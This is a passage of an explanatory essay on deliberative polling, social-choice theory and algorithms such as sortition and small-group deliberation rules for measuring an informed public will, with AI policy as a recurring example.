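# Algorithms for Expressing an Informed Public Will in Real Time

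## What is an informed public will, and how does it differ from a poll?

An informed public will is the collective position of a population whose members have learned about an issue and listened to people who disagree with them. It starts from considered judgements, the views people hold after they receive balanced information and weigh other people's reasons. A stated procedure, called an aggregation rule, then combines these judgements into one collective output. Political scientists have worked since the late 1980s on ways to collect considered judgements. More recently, computer scientists have contributed algorithms that find or write statements a divided group can accept. Some now hope to run the whole process fast enough to guide decisions that AI systems make, or that people make about AI.

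An ordinary opinion poll records raw opinion, the view a person gives without preparation. Raw opinion is often poorly informed. Someone whose opinion is one among millions has almost no chance of affecting the outcome, and so has little reason to spend time studying the issue, however intelligent they are. The economist Anthony Downs called this rational ignorance. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, extend the point from facts to arguments, since weighing the case for and against a policy takes time too. People with a real reason to think about a question might therefore answer it differently.

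Companies and governments are setting rules for AI systems that most people have had little reason to think about, so a poll on those rules mostly collects first reactions. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and other companies joined a November 2025 forum on AI agents. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, its organisers wanted informed opinion that could provide "durable steers" in a fast-moving field. Others doubt that there is a public will to measure. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) describes a "realist" school of democratic theory that sees the public will as mostly a product of manipulation and party loyalty.

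### One question, asked twice

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford asked 393 Americans, before and after a weekend of discussion, whether a chatbot should use a person's past conversations to give better service, even if nobody has told that person. *Meta Community Forum* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 43.7% favoured the practice beforehand and 35.7% opposed it. An ordinary poll would have recorded only these first answers, and a company could fairly have concluded that people leaned in favour. After the weekend, 34.0% were in favour and 51.8% against.

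Some of that movement came from people who had first answered "don't know", whose share fell from 10.4% to 3.9%. But support fell by more, a net loss of nearly ten points. Samples in Brazil, Germany and Spain, which deliberated separately, moved in the same direction.

Support for a version in which the chatbot informs users and lets them view and delete their history rose from 67.3% to 78.0%, so the participants had not simply turned against the use of past conversations. Before the weekend, more Americans in the sample favoured each version than opposed it, but afterwards they distinguished between the two. That is roughly what one would hope to see if people had thought about the matter, though it does not prove that they reached the right answer.

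A considered judgement can be the same as the opinion a person started with. Chang and colleagues point out that an opinion that holds through a weekend of counter-arguments has been tested in a way that the same opinion in a poll has not. On whether developers should train chatbots to offer friendly companionship only, and no romance, the average American score went from 7.50 to 7.55. A poll would have given nearly the same result, but it could not have shown that the opinion would hold after people heard the counter-arguments.

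### How a deliberative poll works

The method behind the Meta forum is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin, now at Stanford, first described in 1988. It is one type of mini-public: a group chosen by lot to mirror a population, which deliberates on its behalf. Other types are smaller or aim at a joint verdict. A citizens' jury has up to two dozen members, who try to agree on recommendations. A citizens' assembly is larger (British Columbia's had about 160 members) and meets over successive weekends to arrive at a recommendation. A deliberative poll usually involves several hundred people and never asks them to agree. Its steps are these:

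1. Organisers recruit a random sample that resembles the population in its main characteristics.
2. Everyone in the sample answers a questionnaire before seeing any material. Up to this point the exercise is a normal poll, and it yields raw opinion.
3. Participants receive a briefing with the arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members hold different views checks it for balance.
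4. Organisers assign participants at random to small groups. A moderator takes each group through the arguments and invites members to add their own.
5. Each group agrees on questions, which it puts to a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Group discussions and panels alternate, issue by issue.
6. Participants answer the same questionnaire again, in private.

If funding is available, a control group answers both questionnaires and does nothing in between. Without a control group, a shift in answers might only reflect what was in the news that month.

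Participants complete the last step in private, without a show of hands, so those who have changed sides, or refused to, face less pressure to go along with the group. The discussion matters too. Fishkin and colleagues point to earlier experiments that tested the components of the process separately, in which people who only received information changed their views little or not at all. This casts doubt on replacing discussion with mailed briefings, which would be far cheaper and might be faster.

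In *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, the opening part of *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), Fishkin and his co-authors say the second questionnaire offers a picture of what the entire public would think under good conditions. Nobody can check this directly, because the entire public never deliberates under such conditions. They also discuss the philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection that if deliberation changes minds, many people who didn't take part will disagree with the result and may not feel that it represents them. The chatbot question is an example. After deliberating, a majority of participants opposed a practice that, judging by their first answers, more of the public favoured than opposed.

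### America in One Room

The best-documented deliberative poll, America in One Room, took place at a Dallas hotel on 19–22 September 2019. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters from across the United States, and all but three stayed to the end. Another 844 formed the control group. Participants met in groups of about 13 and rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, each on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

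Fishkin and colleagues concentrate on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. To qualify, a proposal had to have at least 15% of Democrats at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other, with most of each party leaning the same way as its extreme. These are the questions on which one would least expect a weekend to make a difference, and some of the shifts were enormous:

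| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Give every newborn a government bond that matures at 18 | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |

The control group's positions hardly changed. On 22 of the 26 proposals, the average positions of the two parties moved closer together, and on 20 this shift was statistically significant compared with the control group. But on the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in renewable energy and infrastructure, the parties ended slightly further apart than they began.

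The direction of the shifts is some evidence against the suspicion that the briefing or the experts nudged participants towards the organisers' own politics. Participants moved to the left on four of the five issue areas but clearly to the right on the economy, where Democrats became less supportive of several of their own party's expensive programmes. Opinion also shifted without the Dallas venue and moderators. In 2021 Fishkin and his co-authors ran an online version on climate and energy, with 962 deliberators, 661 controls and an automated moderator, and opinion moved significantly on 66 of 72 propositions. Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear power plants, while most Republicans remained wary of a 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and gas.

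The shifts in Dallas did not last. In the 2024 paper, Fishkin and colleagues average each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a single score, from 0 for the most liberal to 10 for the most conservative. The scores changed considerably over the weekend. By July 2020, ten months later, they had moved much of the way back, and the remaining effect disappeared when the researchers compared participants with the control group. Nobody surveyed the participants between the last day in Dallas and that July, so the new opinions may have faded over most of a year or within weeks.

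In October 2020, at the one-year mark, the researchers asked about the coming presidential election but did not repeat the policy questions. Participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening", in which people who had deliberated followed the campaign more closely, knew more about politics and thought their own opinions more worth hearing. This may be right, but it explains only part of the gap. Across the whole sample, the only channel in their analysis that significantly affected the intention to vote for Biden was the change in policy views over the weekend, which raised the probability by about two percentage points.

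Fishkin and colleagues do not think the fading undermines the method. They argue that a deliberative poll is a consultation, and that what counts is the advice people give while the arguments are fresh, before memories fade and everyone returns to their usual news and friends. This is a fair defence of a one-off consultation, but it works less well for a standing measure of the informed public will. A database of considered judgements would go out of date, and on this evidence it could do so in under a year.

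### Three parts of any system

Deliberative polls, citizens' assemblies and the newer software look so different that they are hard to compare without a common framework. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful one. The paper is about Habermolt, a public website on which AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users, but it argues that any deliberative system has to settle three things: how individual views enter, how the system combines them, and how the result changes when the views change.

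A deliberative poll takes participants' views from the second questionnaire. The organisers combine these views by counting the answers on each proposal separately. The result stays the same unless there is another poll.

The same considered judgements can produce different collective positions, depending on the rule used to count them. The Meta forum also asked how often a chatbot should tell users that they are talking to a machine. After deliberation, 39% of the Americans chose a notice at sign-up, 37% chose periodic reminders, 19% wanted a reminder with every response and 3% wanted no notice at all. If the most popular option wins, the result is a notice at sign-up. But people who want a reminder with every response would presumably prefer periodic reminders to a single notice. If they do, and if the 3% who want no notice would prefer the single notice, then periodic reminders beat the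 sign-up notice head to head, by about 56% to 42%.

The table below applies the three questions to six systems. They include Polis, a website where participants vote on one another's short statements, and the Habermas Machine, a language model that drafts a statement for a group. The entries for the assembly and the software follow Low and colleagues.

| System | How views enter | How they are combined | How the result changes |
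|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poll | Answers without preparation | Counting | A new poll |
| Deliberative poll | Private answers after deliberation | Counting | A new deliberative poll |
| Citizens' assembly | Speech in facilitated groups | Facilitated consensus and a written report | Members persuade one another while the assembly sits |
| Polis | Votes on statements | Software groups people by voting pattern | New votes and statements accumulate |
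| Habermas Machine | Written opinions | A language model drafts a group statement | Members criticise the draft within a round |
| Habermolt | An AI agent interviews its user and writes an opinion | Agents write and rank candidate statements | Any edit triggers a recount |

### What "real time" can mean

People who want an informed public will "in real time" may mean any of three things, and a system can achieve one of them but not the others.

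One meaning of "real time" is instant computation, where the algorithm returns a result within seconds of receiving the inputs. A deliberative poll easily meets this standard, since a laptop can tally a few hundred questionnaires immediately. The slow parts are the weekend of deliberation and the weeks of recruiting and briefing before it.

Another is a result that always reflects the latest inputs. Habermolt, for example, recalculates the winner whenever a user corrects an opinion or an agent proposes a new statement, with no rounds or closing date. The result can still be out of date if people don't update their opinions, and Low and colleagues found that hardly any users revised what their agents had written for them. A running tally of raw opinion would also qualify, but keeping it current would not make the opinions better informed.

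For AI decisions, the sense of "real time" that matters is that a result arrives before the decision it concerns, so the required speed depends on the deadline. Legislators can take months over a statute, which leaves time for a full deliberative poll. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, one such poll, brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado in October 2025 to discuss the proposals in Colorado's law on predictive algorithms, which bear on work, health care and housing. An AI agent about to make a payment for its user leaves only a few seconds, which is too short to convene a mini-public.

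Yet the public can still form a view before a decision is made, by considering the whole class of such decisions in advance. The 503 Americans and Indians at the November 2025 forum were cautious about letting agents act in medical and financial matters, but were open to it with safeguards, such as a rule that the agent must get the user's approval before finalising an action. An agent can instantly apply that rule to a payment that nobody at the forum considered. But the people behind the rule may no longer endorse it by then, given how far opinions in Dallas had slipped back after ten months.

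## Does deliberation make opinions easier to combine?

Combining considered judgements can fail even when every participant is well informed and perfectly consistent. Suppose three people rank three proposals:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These majorities form a cycle, so whichever proposal the group adopts, two of its three members would prefer the same alternative. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet discovered this problem.

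Voting in stages will give the group an answer, but the answer depends on the order of the votes. If the group votes on A against B and then puts the winner against C, the result is C. If it starts with B against C, the result is A, and if it starts with A against C, the result is B. A chair who knows the rankings can pick the winner by setting the agenda.

### Arrow's theorem and Riker's conclusion

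One might hope that a cleverer rule would avoid this. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet five conditions at once. The philosopher Christian List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, states them roughly as follows:

- The rule accepts any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a proper collective ranking, with no circles.
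- If everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how individuals order X and Y, and not on where they place Z.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Majority voting meets all five conditions when there are two options, but with three it can fail the second, as in the example. Rules that award points for each place in a ranking avoid circles but break the fourth condition, which gives people a reason to misreport their views about Z to help X.

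In 1982 the political scientist William Riker concluded from such results that there is no coherent "will of the people" for a democracy to follow, since the outcome can depend on the procedure as much as on the voters. If he was right, informing the public would not help, because the problem comes from combining people's opinions.

List reports that Riker's view has lost ground since then, partly because circles seem to be rare in practice. They are fairly likely if each voter has the same chance of holding each of the six possible rankings of three options. But if some rankings are even slightly more common than others, in a suitable pattern, the chance of a circle falls towards zero as the electorate grows. Another way to avoid the problem is to collect more than rankings, such as ratings like the 0–10 scores in Dallas. List still thinks it is hard to contest that no single rule is best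 for every purpose.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Now suppose that person 3 listens to the others and changes their ranking to C over B over A. Person 3 still likes C best, and no two people share a first choice. But the circle is gone, because B now beats A with the votes of persons 2 and 3, and still beats C with the votes of persons 1 and 2.

The cycle has gone because all three rankings now fit the line A–B–C. They are single-peaked, which means that each person has a favourite point on the line and likes other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Person 3's old ranking did not fit because it put C first but placed B, which is next to C, below A, which is at the far end. No other order of the proposals would have fitted the original rankings, because the middle option of three can never be anyone's last choice on such a line, and every proposal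 was somebody's last choice.

When an odd number of people have single-peaked rankings, the favourite of the person in the middle beats every rival in a head-to-head majority vote. The options in the Meta forum's question about chatbot reminders fall naturally along a line, from no notice to a reminder with every response. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked along that line, the person in the middle wanted periodic reminders, so these would beat the sign-up notice even though the notice was more popular.

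In 2003 List and the political theorist John Dryzek argued that deliberation can produce this structure. In a discussion about energy, for example, participants might come to see that the choice is mainly about cost against cleanliness. They learn where the options lie on a line from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive, with coal at one end, wind at the other, and natural gas in between. Each participant then picks a favourite point on the line and ranks the options by their distance from it. The participants now agree on what the disagreement is about, though not on what to do, and List calls this meta-agreement. Riker himself accepted that a shared line would guarantee a coherent majority, but he expected people to share one only on minor issues.

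Critics reply that this requires a great deal of agreement. *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation* (Sahrani, 2025) recounts the objection that everybody must understand the dimension in the same way and place every option at the same point on it. Many issues also have more than one dimension. However, less structure is enough to prevent circles. The economist Amartya Sen showed that any three options need only include one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last.

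### Measurements before and after deliberation

Whether real deliberation has this effect is an empirical question, and List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, were the first to test it. They took nine deliberative polls in which participants had ranked options on thirteen issues, both before and after the discussion. For each issue they found the line that fitted the most people and calculated

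S = m / n,

where n is the number of participants and m is the number whose rankings fit that line. In the three-person example, S rises from 2/3 to 1.

Across the thirteen issues S rose by 0.101 on average, so about ten more people in every hundred fitted a common line after deliberating. The increase depended heavily on how much attention the issue had already received, and on how much participants knew about it by the end:

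| Prior public attention | Change in S, all participants | Better-informed half | Less-informed half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (7 issues) | +0.141 | +0.209 | +0.133 |
| Moderate (3 issues) | +0.116 | +0.130 | +0.103 |
| High (3 issues) | −0.006 | +0.081 | −0.106 |

(Three of the low-attention polls asked too few factual questions for the split by knowledge, so the last two columns in that row cover four issues.)

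The high-attention issues were the British monarchy, Australia's referendum on becoming a republic, and an airport in New Haven, Connecticut. Participants had presumably already thought about these issues, and S was fairly high before they arrived. So Riker's guess about minor issues was partly right, although "little discussed" describes the pattern better than "minor".

Agreement on first choices rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average, so participants did not simply converge on the same answer. S rose by 0.147 among the better informed and by 0.052 among the rest, which suggests that participants did not merely copy the rankings of politicians they liked. This evidence is weaker, because people who leave a weekend well informed may differ from the others in many ways besides what they learned there.

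The evidence is also narrow, since nine of the thirteen issues concerned electricity in Texas and the high-attention result is based on three cases. Still, a question like how often a chatbot should identify itself is probably closer to Texas electricity than to the British monarchy, because few people start with a settled ranking and the options have an obvious order. If the pattern carries over, deliberation should help most on such questions.

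### When the effect fails in simulations

Polls cannot show what happens inside the discussion, so some researchers have simulated it. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, had simulated participants take turns to announce their rankings. After each announcement, every listener adopts a ranking r that lies between their own and the one they have just heard, choosing the r that minimises

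√( b · d(own, r)² + (1 − b) · d(announced, r)² ).

Here d measures how far apart two rankings are, and b is the listener's bias towards their own opinion, between 0 and 1. Deliberation usually brought the group closer to a looser form of single-peakedness that allows several tied favourites. But when participants were strongly biased towards their own views, it tended to create incoherent group preferences instead of removing them.

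Neither result required meta-agreement. The simulated participants' rankings become more orderly even though the participants have no information about the content of the options. A rise in S after a real deliberative poll therefore doesn't prove that people have come to understand the issue in the same way.

Sahrani tried to include participants' understanding in a model of deliberation. Participants repeatedly average their opinions with those of people they trust, and do the same with their beliefs about where each candidate stands on several policy dimensions. Letting them deliberate about the candidates' positions reduced circles and raised proximity to single-peakedness, as Dryzek and List would predict. Sahrani also fitted the opinion-change part of the model to data from America in One Room and reproduced some of the observed shifts. The model matched the data better when trust depended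 on what Sahrani calls ego than when it depended on knowledge, so the best-informed people in a group may not be the ones who change its opinions.

These simulated people exchange rankings and numbers but not reasons. The models are useful mainly as a warning that talking does not always make opinions orderly, and that stubborn participants are one reason it can fail.

### When the reasons contradict the conclusion

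A shared line helps with rankings, but many public questions have a different shape, in which one answer follows from others. Imagine a three-member panel deciding whether AI agents may make payments without asking their users. The members agree that agents should have this permission if they rarely make mistakes and mistaken payments are reversible, and otherwise not. They disagree about the facts:

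| | Do agents rarely make mistakes? | Are mistaken payments reversible? | Should agents pay without asking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member is consistent, but different majorities accept each reason and reject the conclusion that follows from both. This is the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges.

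List describes two ways to avoid the contradiction. If the panel votes only on the reasons and derives the conclusion from them, agents get permission to pay. If it votes only on the conclusion and leaves the reasons open, they don't. The first procedure seems more in the spirit of deliberation, which is about giving reasons, but here it produces a policy that two of the three members oppose. People may also disagree about which questions count as reasons, and whoever decides that can influence the result.

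Deliberation could remove the contradiction by changing someone's mind about a fact, but it might not. A deliberative poll counts opinions on each proposal separately, so it can run into the problem whenever the proposals are logically connected. An AI system that takes its premises from majority votes and works out the conclusions itself has the same problem, because it could reason without error and still do what most of the public rejected.

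### Building deliberation into the rule

The way a discussion is organised can affect the vote that follows. In *A model of deliberative and aggregative democracy*, Perote-Peña and Piggins (2013) modelled debate followed by voting and found that reaching the correct choice may require careful control over who speaks to whom, as well as a suitable voting rule. In the simulations in *Deliberation and Voting in Approval-Based Multi-Winner Elections*, by Mehra, Sreenivas and Larson, groups that mixed majority and minority members did better than groups that kept them apart. After well-organised deliberation, a simple approval vote performed as well as more elaborate rules.

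Some computer scientists have therefore made the conversations part of the aggregation rule. They represent opinions and outcomes as points on a map and assume that people prefer outcomes closer to their own position. The best outcome is the one with the smallest total distance to everyone's position. A method's distortion is the total distance for the outcome it picks divided by that smallest total, so a perfect method scores 1.

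Goel and Lee (2016), in *Towards large-scale deliberative decision-making*, use groups of three:

1. Every participant starts with one token.
2. The organiser draws three tokens at random and brings their holders together.
3. The three propose and vote until they settle on a participant, who need not be one of them, whose opinion would win a majority among them against any other.
4. That participant receives the three tokens.
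5. The process repeats until one person holds every token, and that person's opinion is the result.

With n participants, the distortion is very likely to be at most 1 plus a term that shrinks in proportion to √(log n / n), so it approaches 1 as the population grows. The number of meetings per person grows only with the square of log n. Goel and Lee prove that, under natural assumptions, any process of this kind that uses two-person meetings instead has a distortion of at least about 9/8 in some cases, no matter how many meetings take place. Two people who are treated equally cannot tell which of them is the outlier, but in a group of three, the other two can outvote an extremist.

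The proof holds only for maps, such as lines, trees and grids, where for any three people one opinion beats all others. This rules out circles like the one between A, B and C within any group of three. The guarantee therefore assumes some of the structure that Dryzek and List hope deliberation will create. Goel and Lee also acknowledge that nobody in their model learns anything. The model finds the middle of the opinions people bring with them, so if those are raw, the result is a summary of raw opinion.

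Groups of three need some way to find out what absent people think. Fain, Goel and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice*, avoid this by having pairs revise a standing proposal:

1. Start with any one participant's favourite outcome as the standing proposal.
2. Draw two people at random and ask them to agree on something they both like at least as much.
3. If they succeed, their agreement becomes the standing proposal. If they fail, the old one stays.
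4. Repeat with new pairs for a fixed number of rounds, and adopt the last proposal.

Fain and colleagues assume that the pair reaches the classic bargaining solution of the mathematician John Nash, which maximises the product of the two people's gains over the standing proposal. On maps of the kind Goel and Lee use, this is the median of three points: the two people's favourites and the standing proposal, which in effect takes the place of a third person. On a line, the median is whichever of the three lies between the other two. After t rounds the expected distortion is at most

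1.208 + 6 / 2^t.

Nine rounds bring it below 1.22, with at most 20 people, whatever the size of the population.

An example shows where the 1.208 comes from. Suppose a university is choosing a package of projects, each item counts equally, and 30% of people want a new gym. If both members of a pair want the gym, it goes into the package. If both oppose it, it comes out, and if they differ, the package stays as it was. In the long run the gym is in the package with probability 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²), or about 15.5%. On average 36.2% of people are unhappy with the decision on the gym, compared with 30% if the university always left it out. The ratio is about 1.207, and it is highest for a minority of roughly this size.

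That is a good average for so few conversations, but about one time in six the university builds a gym that 70% of people didn't want, which a public body might find hard to defend. For comparison, any method that must adopt some participant's favourite has a distortion of 2 in the worst case, and a single round of bargaining cannot guarantee better than 1.316. If the map has no helpful structure, Fain and colleagues can guarantee only a factor of 3, the same as adopting a randomly chosen person's favourite, although their method is less prone to extreme outcomes.

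The more recent *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (Goel, Goyal and Munagala, 2025) does not require a special map. Many small random groups each discuss two options and choose between them, and the option that wins the most head-to-head contests wins overall. Without deliberation, no rule that uses only rankings can guarantee a distortion below 3, or below 2.11 if it may use chance. Groups of three lower the guarantee to 2.81 when each group picks the option with the smaller total distance to its members. Under another model, in which people who care more are more likely to decide the group's choice, groups of four achieve 1.90. Larger groups get closer to 1. These improvements depend on the organiser assigning the pair of options, because if each group names its favourite from all the options, the worst case remains at 3 for any fixed group size.

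Deliberation improves the group's choice by taking into account how strongly people hold their preferences, which a ranking leaves out. A person who barely prefers X can give way to someone who strongly prefers Y. Goel and colleagues find that their guarantees weaken as persuasion depends less on strength of preference, so a group that defers to its most talkative member would lose much of the benefit.

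## What inputs do the algorithms need?

The rules described so far start from a list of people and their preferences. To make that list, organisers have to recruit people, inform them and record what they think. No rule can repair the list if part of the public is missing from it or people's views are recorded wrongly.

### Recruiting by lot

A consultation open to everyone tends to attract people with spare time and strong opinions. Organisers of mini-publics avoid this by inviting thousands of people at random. But many decline, and those who accept still differ from the rest of the population, as college graduates tend to accept more often than others. To correct for this, organisers set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and use software to draw a panel that meets them from those who accepted.

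Quotas conflict with another attraction of a lottery, that everyone has the same chance. Suppose 100 people volunteer for a panel of ten, and 80 of them are graduates, but only half of the population is. If the panel must have exactly five graduates, each graduate has a chance of 5 in 80, or about 6%, and each of the other volunteers has a chance of 5 in 20, or 25%. No method can meet this quota and give everyone 10%. A graduate also has an incentive to lie, since denying their degree would almost quadruple their chance. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) aims partly to make selection resistant to such lies.

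With a single quota, organisers can simply draw from each group separately. But real panels often have quotas on six or seven overlapping characteristics, and then it is computationally hard to find any panel that meets them all. Older programs added one person at a time and avoided anyone who seemed likely to cause trouble with a quota later. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, found that a widely used program of this kind, LEGACY, gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. Their replacement, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on:

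1. Start with a few panels that meet the quotas.
2. Find the lottery over these panels that makes the volunteers' chances as equal as possible.
3. Search for the valid panel that would do most to make the chances more equal, and add it to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new panel would help.
5. Draw one panel using the final lottery.

The list stays short because the fairest lottery never needs more than a small number of panels. Flanigan and colleagues compared the two programs on ten real panels, including these four:

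| Organiser | Volunteers | Places | Average chance | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Sortition Foundation | 161 | 44 | 27.3% | at most 0.15% | 8.6% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

Many volunteers benefited from the improvement. On the median panel, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance of selection under LEGACY than anyone had under LEXIMIN. The computation took between one second and 67 minutes, so it is not the reason recruitment is slow.

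LEXIMIN controls each person's chance of serving, but not who serves with whom. Because it draws from a short list of panels, some volunteers may almost always appear together and others never. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) instead gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance of selection. This is equivalent to drawing whole panels at random until one meets the quotas, which would take far too long in practice. The paper's faster method worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. Its panels tended to have more varied combinations of characteristics than LEXIMIN's, but volunteers' chances of serving were less equal.

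Combinations of characteristics matter because quotas on single characteristics don't guarantee that each combination is represented. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) gives the example of young women. A panel of ten could be half female and half under 40 but have no young women, because it could consist of five older women and five younger men.

The public may also want to see that the draw was honest, which is difficult when software does everything. *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan et al., 2021) proposes preparing a fixed number of valid panels, then picking one in a lottery that anyone can watch, with equal odds for each panel.

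All of these methods divide the chances of selection among the volunteers, so someone who throws the invitation away has no chance. Quotas can correct only for characteristics that the organisers thought to measure. If people who distrust the government ignore its letters, they will be underrepresented even on a panel with the right mix of ages and education levels.

### One person, one voice

A lottery also gives some protection against fake participants, because nobody can join by opening more accounts. Open online consultations lack this protection. If 450 of 1,000 real participants agree with a statement, an attacker can create a majority for it by adding 101 fake accounts.

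Rules that look for agreement across groups can be even easier to attack. If a group has only 50 members and 20 of them agree, 11 fake members who also agree are enough to produce a majority. So the rules designed to protect small groups need the strictest checks on group membership.

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes attacks that disrupt a consultation, for example by flooding it with abuse, from attacks that covertly bias the result. It suggests checking participants when they join, perhaps through a registry of verified people such as Proof of Humanity, and then looking for machine-written text and for accounts that vote in suspiciously similar ways. Detecting machine-written text was a more promising defence in 2023 than it is now. A registry is more reliable, but it only shows that a real person opened the account, and that person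 could still let a chatbot write the answers.

Strict identity checks can also put people at risk. More than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders took part in online dialogues between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. Participants answered anonymously, and the need for anonymity limited which personal details the organisers could collect (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025, *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*). Those details would have helped to show whom the participants represented.

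### The question and the briefing

Whoever writes the question has a lot of influence over the answer. The Americans in the Meta forum, for example, ended up opposing chatbots using past conversations without telling the user, but supporting it if users were told and could delete the history. An organiser who had asked only one of these questions could have reported, with accurate figures, that the public opposed the practice or that it supported it, depending on which question was asked.

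Participants in a deliberative poll can change their minds about the options, but the list stays the same. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) treats this as a weakness, since most policy problems have no natural list of answers. Letting people write their own proposals reduces the organiser's influence, although somebody still has to choose the topic and word the prompt.

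Deliberative polls rely on an advisory committee to check the briefing for balance. In the peacebuilders' dialogues, representatives of each side jointly reviewed every message and question before participants saw it. They also reviewed the statements that went to a final vote, and the results. The organisers treated Palestinian citizens of Israel as a separate side, because dividing people only into Israelis and Palestinians could have marginalised them.

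Israeli participants had said that justifying the attack of 7 October 2023 would cross a red line. Between rounds, some of those reviewing the results worried that this would rule out any discussion of why the attack happened. They eventually agreed that "justification" meant claiming that the attack was morally right, and that explaining its causes was acceptable. Without this distinction, the two sides could have entered the joint dialogue with different understandings of the rules.

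Joint review is good at catching wording that one side finds slanted, but it is less likely to catch an argument that every side has overlooked or would prefer to avoid. The project was a practical effort with little room for controlled comparisons, so nobody knows how much the reviews changed the results.

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* proposes using language models to adapt briefing material to each participant's knowledge and answer their questions, as an expert might in a small meeting. This could help people who struggle with a standard booklet, but it would make balance harder to check, because a committee cannot read thousands of private conversations line by line as it can a single booklet.

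Even a balanced briefing is of little use if people don't understand it. Deliberative polls test understanding with factual questions, and List and colleagues used the answers to separate the better-informed participants from the rest. Organisers could go further and ask participants to state the best argument against their own position, then let opponents judge whether they stated it fairly.

Excluding everyone who fails such a test would probably disproportionately remove people with little education and undo the effect of the quotas. It would be better to report the results separately for those who passed and those who failed. If the two groups reach the same view, misunderstanding is less of a worry.

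Konya, Turan and colleagues use the phrase "proof of understanding" differently, to mean proof that the system has accurately captured participants' views. This requires that nobody has tampered with the data, that any predicted votes match what people think, and that the aggregation is fair. A consultation could pass all three checks even if its participants had misread the briefing.

### Votes, rankings and reasons

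Participants can express a judgement in several ways. On Remesh, the online platform that the peacebuilders used, participants answer a question in their own words. They then read each other's answers, mark the ones they agree with, and choose between two answers at a time. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes using the same format to write policy.

Agreement votes are quick, but they don't show what matters most to people. The peacebuilders' joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders, and at least 90% of participants on every side agreed with each. The votes were therefore little help in deciding which demand to press first. Participants had also ranked the demands, and an immediate ceasefire with the release of all hostages came first.

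Votes and rankings don't record people's reasons. Two people may both oppose letting AI agents make payments, one because agents make mistakes and the other out of a belief that only people should spend money. A more reliable agent might change the first person's mind but not the second's. This difference between a prediction and an aim matters when the public sets standing principles for later cases.

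Written answers can capture reasons, but they take longer to give, and a person or program has to interpret them. Konya, Turan and colleagues expect language models to help with this, but leave open whether a written reaction provides more information per minute than a series of quick votes.

### The will matrix

Most of the software stores these judgements in an approval matrix, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Konya, Turan and colleagues generalise this to a "will matrix", where a column can represent anything that describes a possible future, such as a sentence, a moral principle, or a video of a planned city. Each entry records how well that future matches what the person wants.

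People could never fill in the whole matrix. Konya, Turan and colleagues imagine everyone on Earth contributing one item and then judging other people's items, one every ten seconds, for a year without sleep. They would complete about 0.04% of the matrix.

The paper also sets conditions for treating an entry as evidence of someone's will. The person must act voluntarily and have time to think, and the act must have an effect on the future that both they and the organisers understand. When Taiwan's government used Polis in 2015 to consult on rules for Uber, the invitations explained how the results would inform policy. United Nations staff who used Remesh during the Libyan peace process told participants who would see the results and what those people could do with them. To keep participation voluntary, neither project paid people to take part. However, payment raises participation, and without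 it people who can't spare the time are more likely to stay away.

An appendix works through a simple case to show when a vote really has the effect that the voter expects. An AI agent must choose between two actions. Action 1 would bring about item 1, and action 2 would bring about item 2. The agent adds up everyone's entries for each item,

total for item j = w₁ⱼ + w₂ⱼ + … + w_Nⱼ,

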